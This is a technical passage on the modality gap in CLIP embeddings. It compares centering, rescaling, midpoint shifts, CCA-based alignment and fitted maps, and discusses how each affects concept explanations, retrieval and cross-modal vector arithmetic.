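The first two operations leave almost the same distance between the means, 0.05821 and 0.05817, and have nearly the same effects on all three tasks. This pair therefore does not support Sharma and Saxena's conclusion that similar gap reduction does not imply similar behaviour. The distances match because subtracting the average coordinate along $v$ and deleting each embedding's coordinate along $v$ both move the mean to zero in that direction. The effects on the tasks are similar because, in the notation of the earlier expansion along $v$, the first operation ranks texts for one image by $S_\perp+r_x r_t$ and the second by $S_\perp$ alone, and the product of the two small deviations $r_x$ and $r_t$ rarely changes the order.

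### How rescaling creates a new bias

Deleting $v$ and rescaling did much more damage than deleting $v$ alone. The averages given earlier for CLIP help to explain why. They put the image mean at about 0.39 along the gap direction and the text mean at about −0.44. Take an image at 0.39 and two texts, A at −0.40 and B at −0.48, which match the image equally well in all other directions, with $S_\perp=0.47$:

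| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.314 | 0.283 |
| After deleting $v$ | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| After deleting $v$ and rescaling | 0.557 | 0.582 |

Text A, which lies closer to the images, has the higher original score. Deleting the component along $v$ makes the two scores equal. Rescaling then gives B the higher score, because B had more of its length along $v$, so its remainder is shorter and is enlarged more.

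Sharma and Saxena tested this account on retrieval. Deleting and rescaling lowered average recall from 85.1% to 70.7%. They then multiplied each candidate's score by a power of its length before rescaling, with an exponent calculated from the means, and recall rose to 84.4%. An exponent of 1 would only undo the rescaling. The calculated exponents are larger than 1, so they raise the scores of candidates with a small coordinate along $v$ relative to the others, as the original score does. Most of the loss therefore came from changes to the scores' offsets and scale, rather than from information lost with the direction.

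Full centering also rescales, but it avoids most of this problem. After deletion of $v$, even an unrelated image and text still have a dot product of about 0.32 in CLIP, and dividing this common amount by different lengths gives each text a different bonus. Full centering removes the common amount first. For a concept with remainder $t'$, the average of

$$\frac{x'\cdot t'}{\|t'\|}$$

over the reference images is zero, whatever the length of $t'$. No concept has an advantage in the average picture, at least before we rescale the images too. Dividing by $\|t'\|$ also stops concepts with long remainders from getting extreme scores, a correction that centering without rescaling would lose.

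### Moving both means to the midpoint

The clearest case of equal gaps with unequal effects comes from another common operation, which shifts images and texts towards each other. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* studies it on ten classification datasets with CLIP's ViT-B/32. For a shift of strength $\alpha$, the dot product becomes

$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t+\alpha g)=x\cdot t-\alpha\,g\cdot t+\text{terms that are the same for every text}.$$

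Every class $c$ therefore gains $-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c$ in score, and classes whose texts lie farther from the images gain most. At $\alpha=0.5$ the two means meet at their midpoint, so the centroid gap (the part of the separation due to different means) is zero before rescaling. Average accuracy with this shift was 15.1 percentage points lower than with no shift. Centering also makes the means coincide, but it changed accuracy by between −4.2 and +4.1 points, depending on the dataset.

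The loss at the midpoint is similar to the loss from deleting $v$ and rescaling. With CLIP's averages, the midpoint is at about −0.02 along the gap direction, so the shift removes nearly all of the original bias there. Rescaling creates a bias in the opposite direction.

The study used only the bias $-g\cdot t_c$ to predict which classes would gain predictions. The bias had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the increase in a class's predictions, and the correlation was positive on every dataset. In the setting with the lowest accuracy, 67% of the predictions that changed from right to wrong went to the five most common wrong classes. Subtracting the predicted bias from the scores made predictions less concentrated on every dataset and recovered some of the lost accuracy on most. This is strong evidence that the bias caused part of the accuracy loss.

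Centering after the shift almost completely removed the shift's effect on accuracy. Across strengths from −0.5 to 0.5, accuracy varied by 18.5 points on an average dataset without centering, and by at most 0.7 points on any dataset with it. This is expected, because subtracting the mean cancels any constant shift. The remaining variation comes from rescaling between the two steps.

Chowers and colleagues propose a shift designed to preserve rankings. They remove the gap vector's components along the main directions of variation among the text embeddings, then shift those embeddings by the remainder. This changes all of an image's scores by the same amount, so its nearest text stays the same. In their experiments, the shift left accuracy unchanged but made predictions more stable when noise was added to the text embeddings. It also raised accuracy on reworded answers to questions about pictures.

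For explanations, such a shift can protect a list of words against small disturbances, but it cannot correct a list that is already wrong. The shift also requires a set of texts whose embeddings don't span the whole space. A vocabulary of 15,000 words probably does span it, so nothing would be left of the gap vector unless we ignored the weaker directions of variation.

### What stays the same after centering

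Of the four terms in a concept score, full centering leaves only $x'\cdot t'$, and with it every mismatch between the remainders.

Subtracting the mean does not change the spread of each cloud, because it shifts every embedding in it by the same amount. Lighting, for example, may vary widely among photographs and hardly at all among captions. Centering sets the average lighting to zero, but each photograph still deviates from that average, and there may be no word that matches the deviation. Text embeddings likewise still vary in content found only in texts, such as sentence structure.

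Centering also leaves concept directions unchanged. The image direction for "frisbee", defined earlier as a difference between two average image embeddings, stays the same because the image mean cancels. If it was 50 degrees away from the corresponding difference between two text embeddings before centering, it still is afterwards. Rescaling the centered embeddings changes them somewhat, but it has no mechanism for matching image concepts with text concepts.

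Suppose that after centering, photographs of dogs are at $(1,0)$ and photographs of cars at $(-1,0)$, while the word "dog" is at $(0.6,0.8)$ and "car" at $(-0.6,-0.8)$. The image and text means are both zero, and classification is perfect because every photograph is closer to the right word. But the cosine between a dog photograph and "dog" is only 0.6, so the best reconstruction of the photograph as a multiple of "dog" leaves 64% of its squared length unexplained.

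Such mismatches also occur in real embeddings. Sharma and Saxena found that the distributions of images and texts still differed after full centering in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. In all 23, the remaining difference was spread over several directions. Some of these directions hardly distinguished images from texts but still affected classification and retrieval, so deleting them as leftovers of the gap could remove useful content.

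### Centroid gap and distribution gap

*The Geometry of Compromise* separates what centering corrects, the centroid gap, from what it leaves, the distribution gap. To measure the distribution gap, Liu, Yang and colleagues center both modalities, rescale, and average the cosine distance over $N$ matched pairs:

$$G_D=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{x'_i\cdot y'_i}{\|x'_i\|\,\|y'_i\|}.$$

In their test, centering reduced the centroid gap from 0.686 to 0.020, a drop of 97%. The distribution gap stayed at 0.685.

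The second result follows from the definition: the formula already subtracts the means, so subtracting them beforehand can make little difference. The size of the distribution gap is more informative. A gap of 0.685 means that the average cosine between a centered image and its centered caption is only 0.315, which agrees with the value of roughly 0.3 derived earlier from CLIP's published averages. Even after centering, a whole caption points on average about 72 degrees away from its photograph, and a single word is unlikely to be closer.

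Part of this distance comes from incomplete captions rather than misalignment. Suppose a photograph contains ten equally strong things, each with its own orthogonal direction, and the caption names three of them. Even if each word's direction exactly matches that of the thing it names, the cosine is $\sqrt{3/10}$, or 0.55, and the distribution gap is 0.45. The measure therefore combines the effects of incomplete captions and wrong directions. Adding words to an explanation could fix incompleteness, but not wrong directions.

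Liu and colleagues report that the distribution gap predicts performance on cross-modal tasks much better than the average cosine distance between uncentered pairs does ($R^2$ of 0.986 versus 0.691, where 1 is a perfect prediction). They also found that centering did not change the quality of generated captions, which stayed at 0.250 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human captions. But in the captioning experiment described earlier, centering nearly doubled the CIDEr score. The benefit of matching the means therefore depends on the system that uses the embeddings and on the measure.

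### Centering compared with removing atoms

Another way to remove the gap is to rebuild each embedding from a learned dictionary without its unimodal atoms. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla and colleagues compared this with centering and with shifting both means to the midpoint. They applied every method to embeddings reconstructed by the autoencoder, so that reconstruction errors affected all of them. They took the means from LAION, the autoencoders' training data, even when they tested on COCO or ImageNet.

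Their Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, one would have to move the image embeddings to turn their cloud into the cloud of texts. These are averages over six models, worked out from the published values. Task performance is the share of correct first results in retrieval for LAION and COCO, and zero-shot accuracy for ImageNet:

| Data | Method | Difference between means | Wasserstein distance | Task performance |
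|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | None | 0.77 | 0.79 | 82.0% |
| LAION | Centering | 0.01 | 0.69 | 83.1% |
| LAION | Shift to midpoint | 0.01 | 0.50 | 73.6% |
| LAION | No unimodal atoms | 0.05 | 0.52 | 79.4% |
| COCO | None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 61.1% |
| COCO | Centering | 0.43 | 0.63 | 61.6% |
| COCO | Shift to midpoint | 0.43 | 0.48 | 50.0% |
| COCO | No unimodal atoms | 0.16 | 0.44 | 55.9% |
| ImageNet | None | 0.93 | 0.76 | 44.0% |
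| ImageNet | Centering | 0.40 | 0.66 | 46.0% |
| ImageNet | Shift to midpoint | 0.38 | 0.43 | 41.5% |
| ImageNet | No unimodal atoms | 0.15 | 0.46 | 44.7% |

On LAION, centering and the midpoint shift both reduce the difference between the means to 0.01, but their performance differs by almost ten points. The shift's low Wasserstein distance is misleading because adding the same vector to every embedding crowds them into a narrow cone, where distances are small anyway. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added a random vector instead of the midpoint, the distance on LAION fell further, to 0.22, although a random vector cannot align the embeddings.

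Centering and atom removal are easier to compare, since both leave the embeddings spread around zero. Centering performed best on every dataset but barely brought the distributions closer together. Removing unimodal atoms brought them much closer but lowered retrieval by two to six points compared with the unchanged reconstructions. For OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, whose recall on LAION hardly depends on unimodal atoms, the Wasserstein distance was 0.56 after removing them and 0.67 after centering.

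Even two samples from the same distribution would have a positive Wasserstein distance between them, because points in a space of several hundred dimensions rarely lie close together. Comparing one half of the images with the other would give a baseline for the distances after centering.

A smaller distance would not by itself make an explanation more complete. For example, an image-only atom for badly cropped pictures carries information about a photograph. Deleting that atom makes the embedding easier to describe in words because it removes information that the words could not express.

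### The choice of reference set

The table also shows that the means depend on the data. On LAION, centering with LAION's own means removes nearly all the difference between the modalities. With the same means, an average of 0.43 remains on COCO and 0.40 on ImageNet, and individual models range from 0.34 to 0.51. Much of this may come from the texts, since web captions, full descriptive sentences and class names in a template have different average embeddings. A mean calculated from one kind of text is therefore risky to reuse for another, such as a vocabulary of single words.

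We have already seen that a centered explanation depends on the reference images. To see how, let $\mu_R$ be the mean of the chosen reference set and $\mu_S$ the mean of the images we want to explain. The score of a concept is then

$$(x-\mu_R)\cdot t'=(x-\mu_S)\cdot t'+(\mu_S-\mu_R)\cdot t'.$$

The last term is the same for every image in the collection but differs between concepts, so it is a new concept bias that comes from the choice of reference set.

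In the earlier example, the photograph of the boxer on the beach has the remainder $(0,0.3,0.1)$. Relative to a general set of images, "dog" scores 0.15 and "beach" 0.05. If the reference set instead contains only photographs of dogs, and their average remainder is $(0,0.3,0)$, subtracting that average leaves $(0,0,0.1)$. "Beach" still scores 0.05, but "dog" scores zero. The explanation omits the photograph's main subject because all the reference images share it.

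The score of "dog" falls gradually as dogs become more common in the reference images. If a share $p$ of those images show dogs and the rest average to zero, the score is $0.15\,(1-p)$, which falls below that of "beach" once more than two thirds of the images show dogs. The resulting list may be suitable for explaining how this dog photograph differs from others, but it would be wrong to read it as a list of what the photograph contains.

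If the mean subtracted from chest X-ray embeddings came from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, all the X-rays would differ from it in much the same way. Words such as "x-ray", "black and white" and "ribs" would lead every explanation, and words that distinguish one patient from another would rank far lower or fall below the threshold of a sparse decomposition. A mean calculated from X-rays would bring out the differences between patients but hide whatever most of them have in common. If most of the reference patients had pneumonia, the word "pneumonia" would get too little weight.

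There is some indirect evidence from satellite images. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, centering helped most on the satellite images of EuroSAT. Accuracy rose by 4.1 points with the template "a satellite photo of a", and by as much as 15.3 points with the general "a photo of a". The general template leaves out the view from above that all these images share, so class names that happen to suit that view may have had an advantage in every image. Subtracting the mean of the satellite images would remove that advantage. This fits the account above, but a direct test would center the same images once with their own mean and once with COCO's.

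Accuracy fell most, by 4.2 points, on Flowers102, where some kinds of flower have many more test images than others. This may be because the mean is weighted towards the common flowers, so subtracting it lowers their scores more. Computing the mean from a reference set with equal numbers of images from each class would test this.

### Shrinking the shared directions

Centering can also harm retrieval more than the small changes in the tables suggest. *TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested 24 CLIP models on COCO's validation set and measured RSUM, the sum of six recall percentages. Each percentage is how often the right item is among the first 1, 5 or 10 results, with either images or captions as queries. Centering lowered RSUM by 20.2 on average, or about 3.4 points per recall. Deleting two directions, which align with the common mean of both modalities and with the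 gap, lowered it by 48.6 and hurt every model.

Multiplying the coordinates along the same two directions by 0.9 raised RSUM by 7.8 on average and helped every model, but multiplying them by 0.7 lowered RSUM on average. Alomari and colleagues conclude that these directions contain useful content but influence the scores too much. RSUM adds the results for finding captions and finding images, so an average gain or loss may hide different effects on the two tasks.

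Their full method finds directions along which an image agrees more with the wrong captions closest to it than with its true caption. It shrinks these directions, which make up a quarter of the total. This improved retrieval on COCO's test set for all 21 models they tried, by 16.8 RSUM on average. Across the 18 models for which they report the gap, its median length changed by 0.1%. So image-text matching can improve considerably while the gap stays almost the same size.

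These results are less favourable to centering than those of Dhimoïla and colleagues, who found that it slightly improved retrieval on COCO. They used reconstructed embeddings and means from LAION, so the two experiments differ in more than one respect. Sharma and Saxena's loss of 1.4 points falls between the two sets of results. Overall, centering seems to help classification more often than it helps retrieval.

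### Testing explanations directly

Nearly all of this evidence is about accuracy or retrieval, so it bears only indirectly on explanations. If an explanation lists ten words with weights, centering could improve the order of the last nine without changing accuracy. It could also raise accuracy by removing a bias between class names and still give "beach" twice the weight it should have. SpLiCE's ablation found that alignment made the chosen words more relevant to human captions, which is more direct evidence, but it did not test the weights.

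Researchers could test the explanations directly by editing a frisbee into a few hundred photographs, or removing one, and comparing the word weights before and after. The weight of "frisbee" should change, and the weights of unrelated words should change little. Comparing raw scores cancels the concept bias, but in a sparse decomposition the bias can still determine whether "frisbee" passes the threshold, so the test should include cases where the word was missing from the list before the edit.

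To test how well a method ranks words for a single image, researchers need people to mark which concepts are visible and which are prominent. They could then check these labels against the rankings from raw embeddings, each of the four operations, and centering with several reference sets. The labels should also cover concepts that are typical of the scene but absent from the image, since a model may score "wing" highly for any bird, even when its wings are hidden.

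Researchers need to measure the distance between a concept's image and text directions without using a classifier. They can estimate the image direction from matched photographs with and without the concept, then compute its cosine with the centered text direction. High cosines for most concepts would mean that centering is enough to name them. If the cosines stayed low for plainly visible concepts, the text directions would need to be rotated or otherwise transformed before they could describe images accurately.

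## Alignment methods that go beyond the means

Centering cannot match a concept's direction among images with its direction among texts, so several methods learn the correspondence from image-text pairs. The resulting directions no longer show what the text encoder alone associates with a word.

### Whitening and canonical correlation analysis

Whitening rescales a centered cloud until it has the same variance in every direction. Write $x'_i$ and $y'_i$ for the centered embeddings of image $i$ and its caption. Three covariance matrices describe how they vary within each modality and together:

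$$\Sigma_I=\frac1n\sum_i x'_i x_i'^{\top},\qquad \Sigma_T=\frac1n\sum_i y'_i y_i'^{\top},\qquad \Sigma_{IT}=\frac1n\sum_i x'_i y_i'^{\top}.$$

The whitened embeddings are $\tilde x=\Sigma_I^{-1/2}x'$ and $\tilde y=\Sigma_T^{-1/2}y'$.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, looks for an image direction $u$ and a text direction $v$ such that $x'\cdot u$ and $y'\cdot v$ correlate as strongly as possible over the matched pairs. It then looks for the next-best pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A single matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, gives all of them:

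$$\Sigma_I^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{IT}\,\Sigma_T^{-1/2}=Q_I\,S\,Q_T^{\top}.$$

The diagonal of $S$ lists the correlations. $Q_I$ and $Q_T$ rotate the whitened images and texts so that each coordinate of one corresponds to the same coordinate of the other.

Suppose every photograph shows a dog ($a=1$) or a car ($a=-1$), either indoors ($b=1$) or outdoors ($b=-1$), and all four combinations are equally common. After centering, let

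$$x'=a\,(2,0)+b\,(0,1),\qquad y'=a\,(0.6,0.8)+b\,(-0.8,0.6).$$

A photograph of a dog indoors is then at $(2,1)$. Its dot products with the four captions are:

| Caption | Centered embedding | After centering | After CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog indoors | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | 2 |
| dog outdoors | (1.4, 0.2) | 3 | 0 |
| car indoors | (−1.4, −0.2) | −3 | 0 |
| car outdoors | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | −2 |

With centering alone, the photograph matches "dog outdoors" best. Whitening halves the first coordinate of the images, which moves the photograph to $(1,1)$. It leaves the texts unchanged because their variance is already 1 in every direction. CCA then rotates the texts clockwise by 53 degrees, so every caption coincides with its photograph.

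*Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) uses a simpler correction that matches each coordinate's standard deviation as well as its mean. In the example, this would double the texts' first coordinate and widen the lead of "dog outdoors" from 2 to 5.2, because stretching along fixed axes can't undo a rotation.

### Keeping the strength of a direction

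Whitening can remove information about which concept dominates an embedding. In the example, "dog" accounts for four-fifths of the squared length of $(2,1)$ but only half that of $(1,1)$, so an explanation based on whitened coordinates would not show that the dog dominates.

*COMET* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by decomposing $\Sigma_{IT}$ without whitening. The paired directions then maximise covariance, which depends on the strength of each signal as well as their correlation. In the example, it finds the same rotation and ranks "dog or car" first, with a covariance of 2 against 1.

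Zhu and colleagues applied it to a model of sound and text with 1,024 dimensions. The first 100 pairs of directions supplied nearly all of the similarity between matching clips and captions. When they kept only those 100, the correct clip ranked first for 17.3% of captions, compared with 17.4% before. When they instead used the 100 main directions of variation in each modality separately, the figure was 0.06%, because the third direction for sounds, for example, need not correspond to the third for texts.

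Paired directions also let researchers choose names without crossing the gap. Zhu and colleagues listed the captions that scored highest on each text direction, and one list was mostly about falling coins. The matching audio direction can take the same name because scores on the two directions vary together across the matched pairs. This method can name only content that the captions mention.

### SCoCCA

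Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, use CCA to explain CLIP's image embeddings. The method has three steps:

1. Run CCA on matched image and text embeddings and build a dictionary $C=\Sigma_I^{1/2}Q_I$, keeping the first $k$ columns. The factor $\Sigma_I^{1/2}$ undoes the whitening, so the atoms lie in the ordinary space of centered images.
2. Average the centered image embeddings of each labelled class, such as all photographs of beagles. Compute the cosine of every atom with every class mean, and give each atom one class name so that the total cosine is as high as possible.
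3. Decompose a new image with a Lasso, as SpLiCE does, but allow negative weights.

Gordon and colleagues justify using CCA by splitting CLIP's training loss into a term that rewards similarity between matched pairs and a term that penalises similarity between each image and all texts. On whitened embeddings, the first term is proportional to the CCA objective. The second has no counterpart there, so it doesn't follow that CCA lowers the total loss.

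One experiment compared SCoCCA with other methods, including TCAV and Varimax, on 500 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using CLIP's ViT-L/14. TCAV learns one direction per class from labelled images. Varimax, the rotation from *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, finds its directions from images without labels or text.

| Measure | SCoCCA | SpLiCE | Varimax | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in class probability after removing the class's concept | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
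| Gain for another class after moving the weight to its concept | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Zero-shot accuracy (original CLIP: 0.75) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Cosine of reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Share of squared weight in the ten strongest concepts | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Hoyer sparsity (1 = a single concept) | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

### Does the comparison isolate the gap?

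Varimax and TCAV build their dictionaries without text, and removing a concept works about as well with them as with SCoCCA. Most of SCoCCA's advantage over SpLiCE therefore doesn't require aligning images with text. The modality gap could still be harming SpLiCE, since image directions avoid it, but the methods also differ in other ways.

SpLiCE's dictionary had about 15,000 common words and phrases plus the class names, while SCoCCA's had one atom per class. Removing "beagle" from a SpLiCE explanation leaves "hound" and "puppy", just as removing two words from SpLiCE's descriptions of portraits left information about glasses. A small drop in probability may therefore reflect overlapping words rather than misaligned ones.

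SCoCCA also uses many more concepts per image than SpLiCE. Its accuracy was highest when about half of its weights were zero, which leaves roughly 250 active concepts, too many to read. The Hoyer scores are a poor way to compare the two methods because they depend on dictionary size. A code with 250 equal weights would score 0.31 with 500 atoms and 0.88 with 15,500. The share of squared weight in the ten strongest concepts is easier to compare, and by that measure SpLiCE's explanations are far more concentrated.

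We can learn little about the role of text from the reconstruction figures. The texts affect only the rotation $Q_I$, and if we keep as many atoms as there are dimensions, $\Sigma_I^{1/2}Q_I$ reconstructs every image exactly for any rotation. For ViT-B/32, 500 atoms cover nearly all of the 512 dimensions, and SCoCCA and Varimax both reached a cosine of 1.00.

SpLiCE's figures, an average cosine of 0.58 and a published average relative squared error of 0.35, are also hard to reconcile. A reconstruction with cosine $c$ has a relative squared error of at least $1-c^2$, so with an average cosine of 0.58, the average error must be at least 0.42 unless some cosines are negative.

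### Text prompts as class labels

The text itself may contribute even less to SCoCCA than these comparisons suggest. ImageNet has class labels but no captions, and the example that Gordon and colleagues give of a text is "An image of a beagle". Presumably every photograph of a beagle was paired with that same sentence. If $\pi_j$ is the share of images in class $j$, $p_j$ their mean centered embedding and $t_j$ the prompt, then

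$$\Sigma_{IT}=\sum_j \pi_j\,p_j\,(t_j-\mu_T)^{\top}.$$

Every atom with a nonzero correlation is therefore a weighted sum of the class means $p_j$, and step 2 then compares the atom to these means.

The wording of the prompts would not matter either. CCA finds the same image directions after any invertible linear map of the texts, and such a map can turn 500 linearly independent prompts into any other 500 linearly independent vectors. Without regularisation, we could therefore replace "An image of a beagle" with an unrelated sentence, provided each class kept its own sentence. This agrees with a known result, restated in *Designing various component analysis at will* (2012), that when one of the two sets of data consists of class labels, CCA reduces to Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard way to find directions that separate classes.

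Under this pairing, SCoCCA finds directions that separate the classes and names them after the class means. The evaluation then measures how well these directions control a classifier of the same classes, so we should expect high scores whether or not the text encoder places "beagle" correctly.

Whether this is a weakness depends on what we want to explain. Directions fitted to images are better for finding out what an image embedding contains. In two published examples, SCoCCA's atoms for "microwave" and "traffic light" retrieved COCO photographs that clearly showed the object, whereas SpLiCE's word "microwave" retrieved photographs of whole kitchens.

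To explain why zero-shot classification chose "boxer", we need the direction the classifier used, which is the raw text embedding. If that embedding lies between the dog and athlete meanings of the word, a text dictionary can reveal the ambiguity, but a direction fitted to photographs labelled as boxer dogs hides it.

A fairer test of alignment would compare centered text embeddings with text embeddings that CCA had mapped into image space, using the same 500 class names, Lasso and number of active concepts for both. Fitting the CCA map on captions of other classes would mean that any improvement came from a general correspondence between images and text.

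### What LABCLIP recovers

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) shows that a fitted map can also reveal content that raw text directions miss. CLIP often confuses a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere with one of a blue cube and a red sphere. The researchers asked whether the image embedding lacks information about which color belongs to which shape, or whether the comparison with text fails to use it.

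They first trained linear classifiers on image embeddings to predict the colour of a named object, testing them on combinations of two objects that were absent from training. They then trained a matrix $A$ for the text embeddings and replaced the score $x\cdot t$ with $x\cdot(At)$. This method, LABCLIP, leaves both encoders unchanged. Training starts with the identity matrix and uses a contrastive loss, with captions whose colours are swapped as extra wrong answers. The table gives test results for simple shapes (CLEVR) and coloured animals (PUG:SPARE):

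| Measure | CLEVR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a named object from the image embedding (chance: 0.12) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Right caption against swapped caption, CLIP (chance: 0.50) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Right caption against swapped caption, LABCLIP | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Cosine between image and text classifier weights, CLIP | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Cosine between image and text classifier weights, LABCLIP | 0.75 | 0.65 |

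The image embeddings therefore contain the pairing of colours and objects, in a form that a linear classifier can recover. A word list such as "red, blue, cube, sphere" omits this pairing, and even comparing the embeddings with full captions barely detects it without the map. So an embedding may contain a property that its text-based explanation lacks.

The last two rows compare a property's direction among images with its direction among texts, which is close to the measurement needed for explanations. But a classifier's weights also depend on how the rest of the data vary, so a cosine of 0.20 may overstate the misalignment.

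The concept bias could also cause part of the failure. If "red cube and blue sphere" always outscored the swapped caption, CLIP would be right on half of a balanced set of images. Centering the images would remove that bias, but Koishigarina and colleagues compared LABCLIP only with uncentered CLIP. The low cosines suggest that centering would not be enough to fix the failure.

### The limits of a map trained for one purpose

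LABCLIP's success depends on which pairs its training data covers. On an existing benchmark that keeps certain pairs, such as brown cubes, out of training, its accuracy was 1.29%. When the images were redistributed so that every pair occurred in training, its accuracy was 94.3%. The map has evidently learned to match familiar combinations but doesn't extend to new ones.

Training a map on attributes did not improve its score on a test of spatial relations. It scored 0.31, the same as CLIP, while a map trained on spatial captions scored 0.54.

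The map can also make simple labels less accurate. With a map trained on COCO captions, zero-shot accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.56 to 0.46 on ImageNet. The original text directions are therefore better for naming single objects, even though LABCLIP is much better at matching colours to objects.

LABCLIP reduced the modality gap, measured as the distance between the means, on COCO and on two collections of animal pictures. It widened the gap slightly on CLEVR, although accuracy there rose from 0.58 to 0.95. These distances are hard to interpret because $A$ can change the length of the text embeddings as well as their direction.

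### Staying close to the words

Some fitted maps used for explanations leave the modality gap unchanged. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), like Balasubramanian and colleagues, map the features of other vision models to CLIP's image embeddings, which the gap still separates from the text embeddings they are compared with.

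Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, make the trade-off between words and accuracy adjustable. Their method, EZPC, starts with a matrix $A$ whose columns are the text embeddings of concept phrases. It computes concept scores for both the image and the class name, and explains a prediction by their products:

$$\text{score}=(A^{\top}x)\cdot(A^{\top}t)=\sum_j (a_j\cdot x)\,(a_j\cdot t).$$

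Training balances a matching loss, which keeps each column $a_j$ close to its phrase, and a reconstruction loss with weight $\lambda$, which keeps the predictions close to CLIP's. The reconstruction loss can't keep the columns matched to their phrases, because the score depends only on $AA^{\top}$. If we rotate the concept coordinates, every prediction stays the same, but the columns no longer correspond to their phrases.

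Ozdemir and colleagues trained on 80 of 100 ImageNet classes and measured the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes. CLIP itself scored 0.693.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.358 |
| 0.1 | 0.630 |
| 1 | 0.682 |
| 100 | 0.692 |

In the published examples, the concepts suited the image at $\lambda=1$, but at $\lambda=100$ some of the strongest concepts were unrelated to it. Gaining the last 0.01 of accuracy thus seems to make the explanation less relevant, though the evidence for this is a few pictures.

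The low accuracy at $\lambda=0.01$ could occur even if the phrases point in the right directions, because EZPC doesn't center its text embeddings. All columns therefore share a large part of the text mean, which favours class names close to that mean. Starting from centered phrases would show how much of the loss a fitted map is needed to repair.

Even at the preferred setting, some explanations named things that were not in the picture. For a photograph of the sea, the strongest concepts included a hammock and a paddleboard, which are associated with the class. EZPC's losses reward agreement with the phrases and with CLIP's predictions, and neither measures whether the image shows the concept.

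## When adding and subtracting text vectors fails on images

Cross-modal vector arithmetic changes an image embedding by adding or subtracting text vectors, whereas the methods so far use text only to describe the embedding. To turn the dog in the beach photograph into a cat, we would add the embedding of "cat" to the photograph's embedding and subtract the embedding of "dog". We could then use the result to search for a similar photograph with a cat, or to test how a classifier would respond if the dog were a cat.

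### What cancels in a difference

An edit from concept $A$ to concept $B$ with strength $\lambda$ is

$$q=x+\lambda\,(t_B-t_A).$$

Both texts contain the text mean, so it cancels, and $t_B-t_A=t'_B-t'_A$. Suppose we now look for the real photograph $z$ that is most similar to $q$. Apart from a constant, its score is

$$q\cdot z=x\cdot z+\lambda\,(t'_B-t'_A)\cdot z'.$$

The words affect the ranking only through the differences between their vectors, so a constant gap of any size cancels out and does no harm here. The variation between image-caption pairs, which Zhang and colleagues model as noise, does not cancel.

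Other kinds of arithmetic keep an offset:

| Operation | Remaining means |
|---|---|
| $x+\lambda(t_B-t_A)$ | $\mu_I$ |
| $x+t_B$ | $\mu_I+\mu_T$ |
| $x-t_A$ | $\mu_I-\mu_T$, the gap vector |
| $(x+t_B)/2$ | $(\mu_I+\mu_T)/2$ |

Adding a word to an image query favors photographs closer to the text mean, whatever the word is, and subtracting one favors photographs farther from it. Averaging a photograph with a text gives a point between the image and text clouds, where there are normally no images or texts. *Joint Visual-Textual Embedding for Multimodal Style Search* (2019) describes a product search that adds the embeddings of wanted attributes to a picture's embedding and subtracts those of unwanted ones. With three wanted attributes and one unwanted, the query contains a net two copies of the text mean. Centering the text embeddings first would remove the offset in each of these cases.

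### What a good edit requires

Even without an offset, the edit may not match what happens to an image embedding when the picture changes. Let $d_I$ be the average embedding of photographs with $B$ minus that of similar photographs with $A$, and let $d_T=t_B-t_A$. A good edit has to meet three conditions:

- $d_T$ points in the same direction as $d_I$.
- $\lambda$ makes the step as long as the change among images.
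- The step leaves other attributes unchanged.

If the cosine between $d_T$ and $d_I$ is 0.3, a step of length 1 moves the embedding 0.3 in the intended direction and about 0.95 at right angles to it. Raising $\lambda$ lengthens the step but doesn't change this ratio. A step of 3.3 moves the embedding a full unit in the intended direction, but also moves it 3.2 at right angles.

A cosine of 0.3 is realistic for CLIP. With the averages given earlier for matching and unrelated pairs, two unrelated photographs and their captions give

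$$(x_B-x_A)\cdot(y_B-y_A)\approx0.30+0.30-0.15-0.15=0.30.$$

The two differences have lengths of about 1.03 and 0.99, which gives a cosine of 0.29. The cosine for a single concept may be higher, because averaging over many photographs removes much of what individual captions leave out. The cosines of 0.20 and 0.09 between image and text classifiers in the LABCLIP study suggest that it may also be lower.

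The third condition is that the same step works in every context. If "red" adds the same vector to "car" as to "bus", one difference vector can recolour both. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) found that CLIP's embedding of a composite phrase is approximately the sum of one vector for each concept in the phrase. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) found a similar structure among image embeddings after accounting for noise in the photographs and the curvature of the sphere on which the embeddings lie. Each result covers only one modality, so "red" could still point in different directions for images and text even if both sets of embeddings were perfectly additive.

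### Editing image searches with SIMAT

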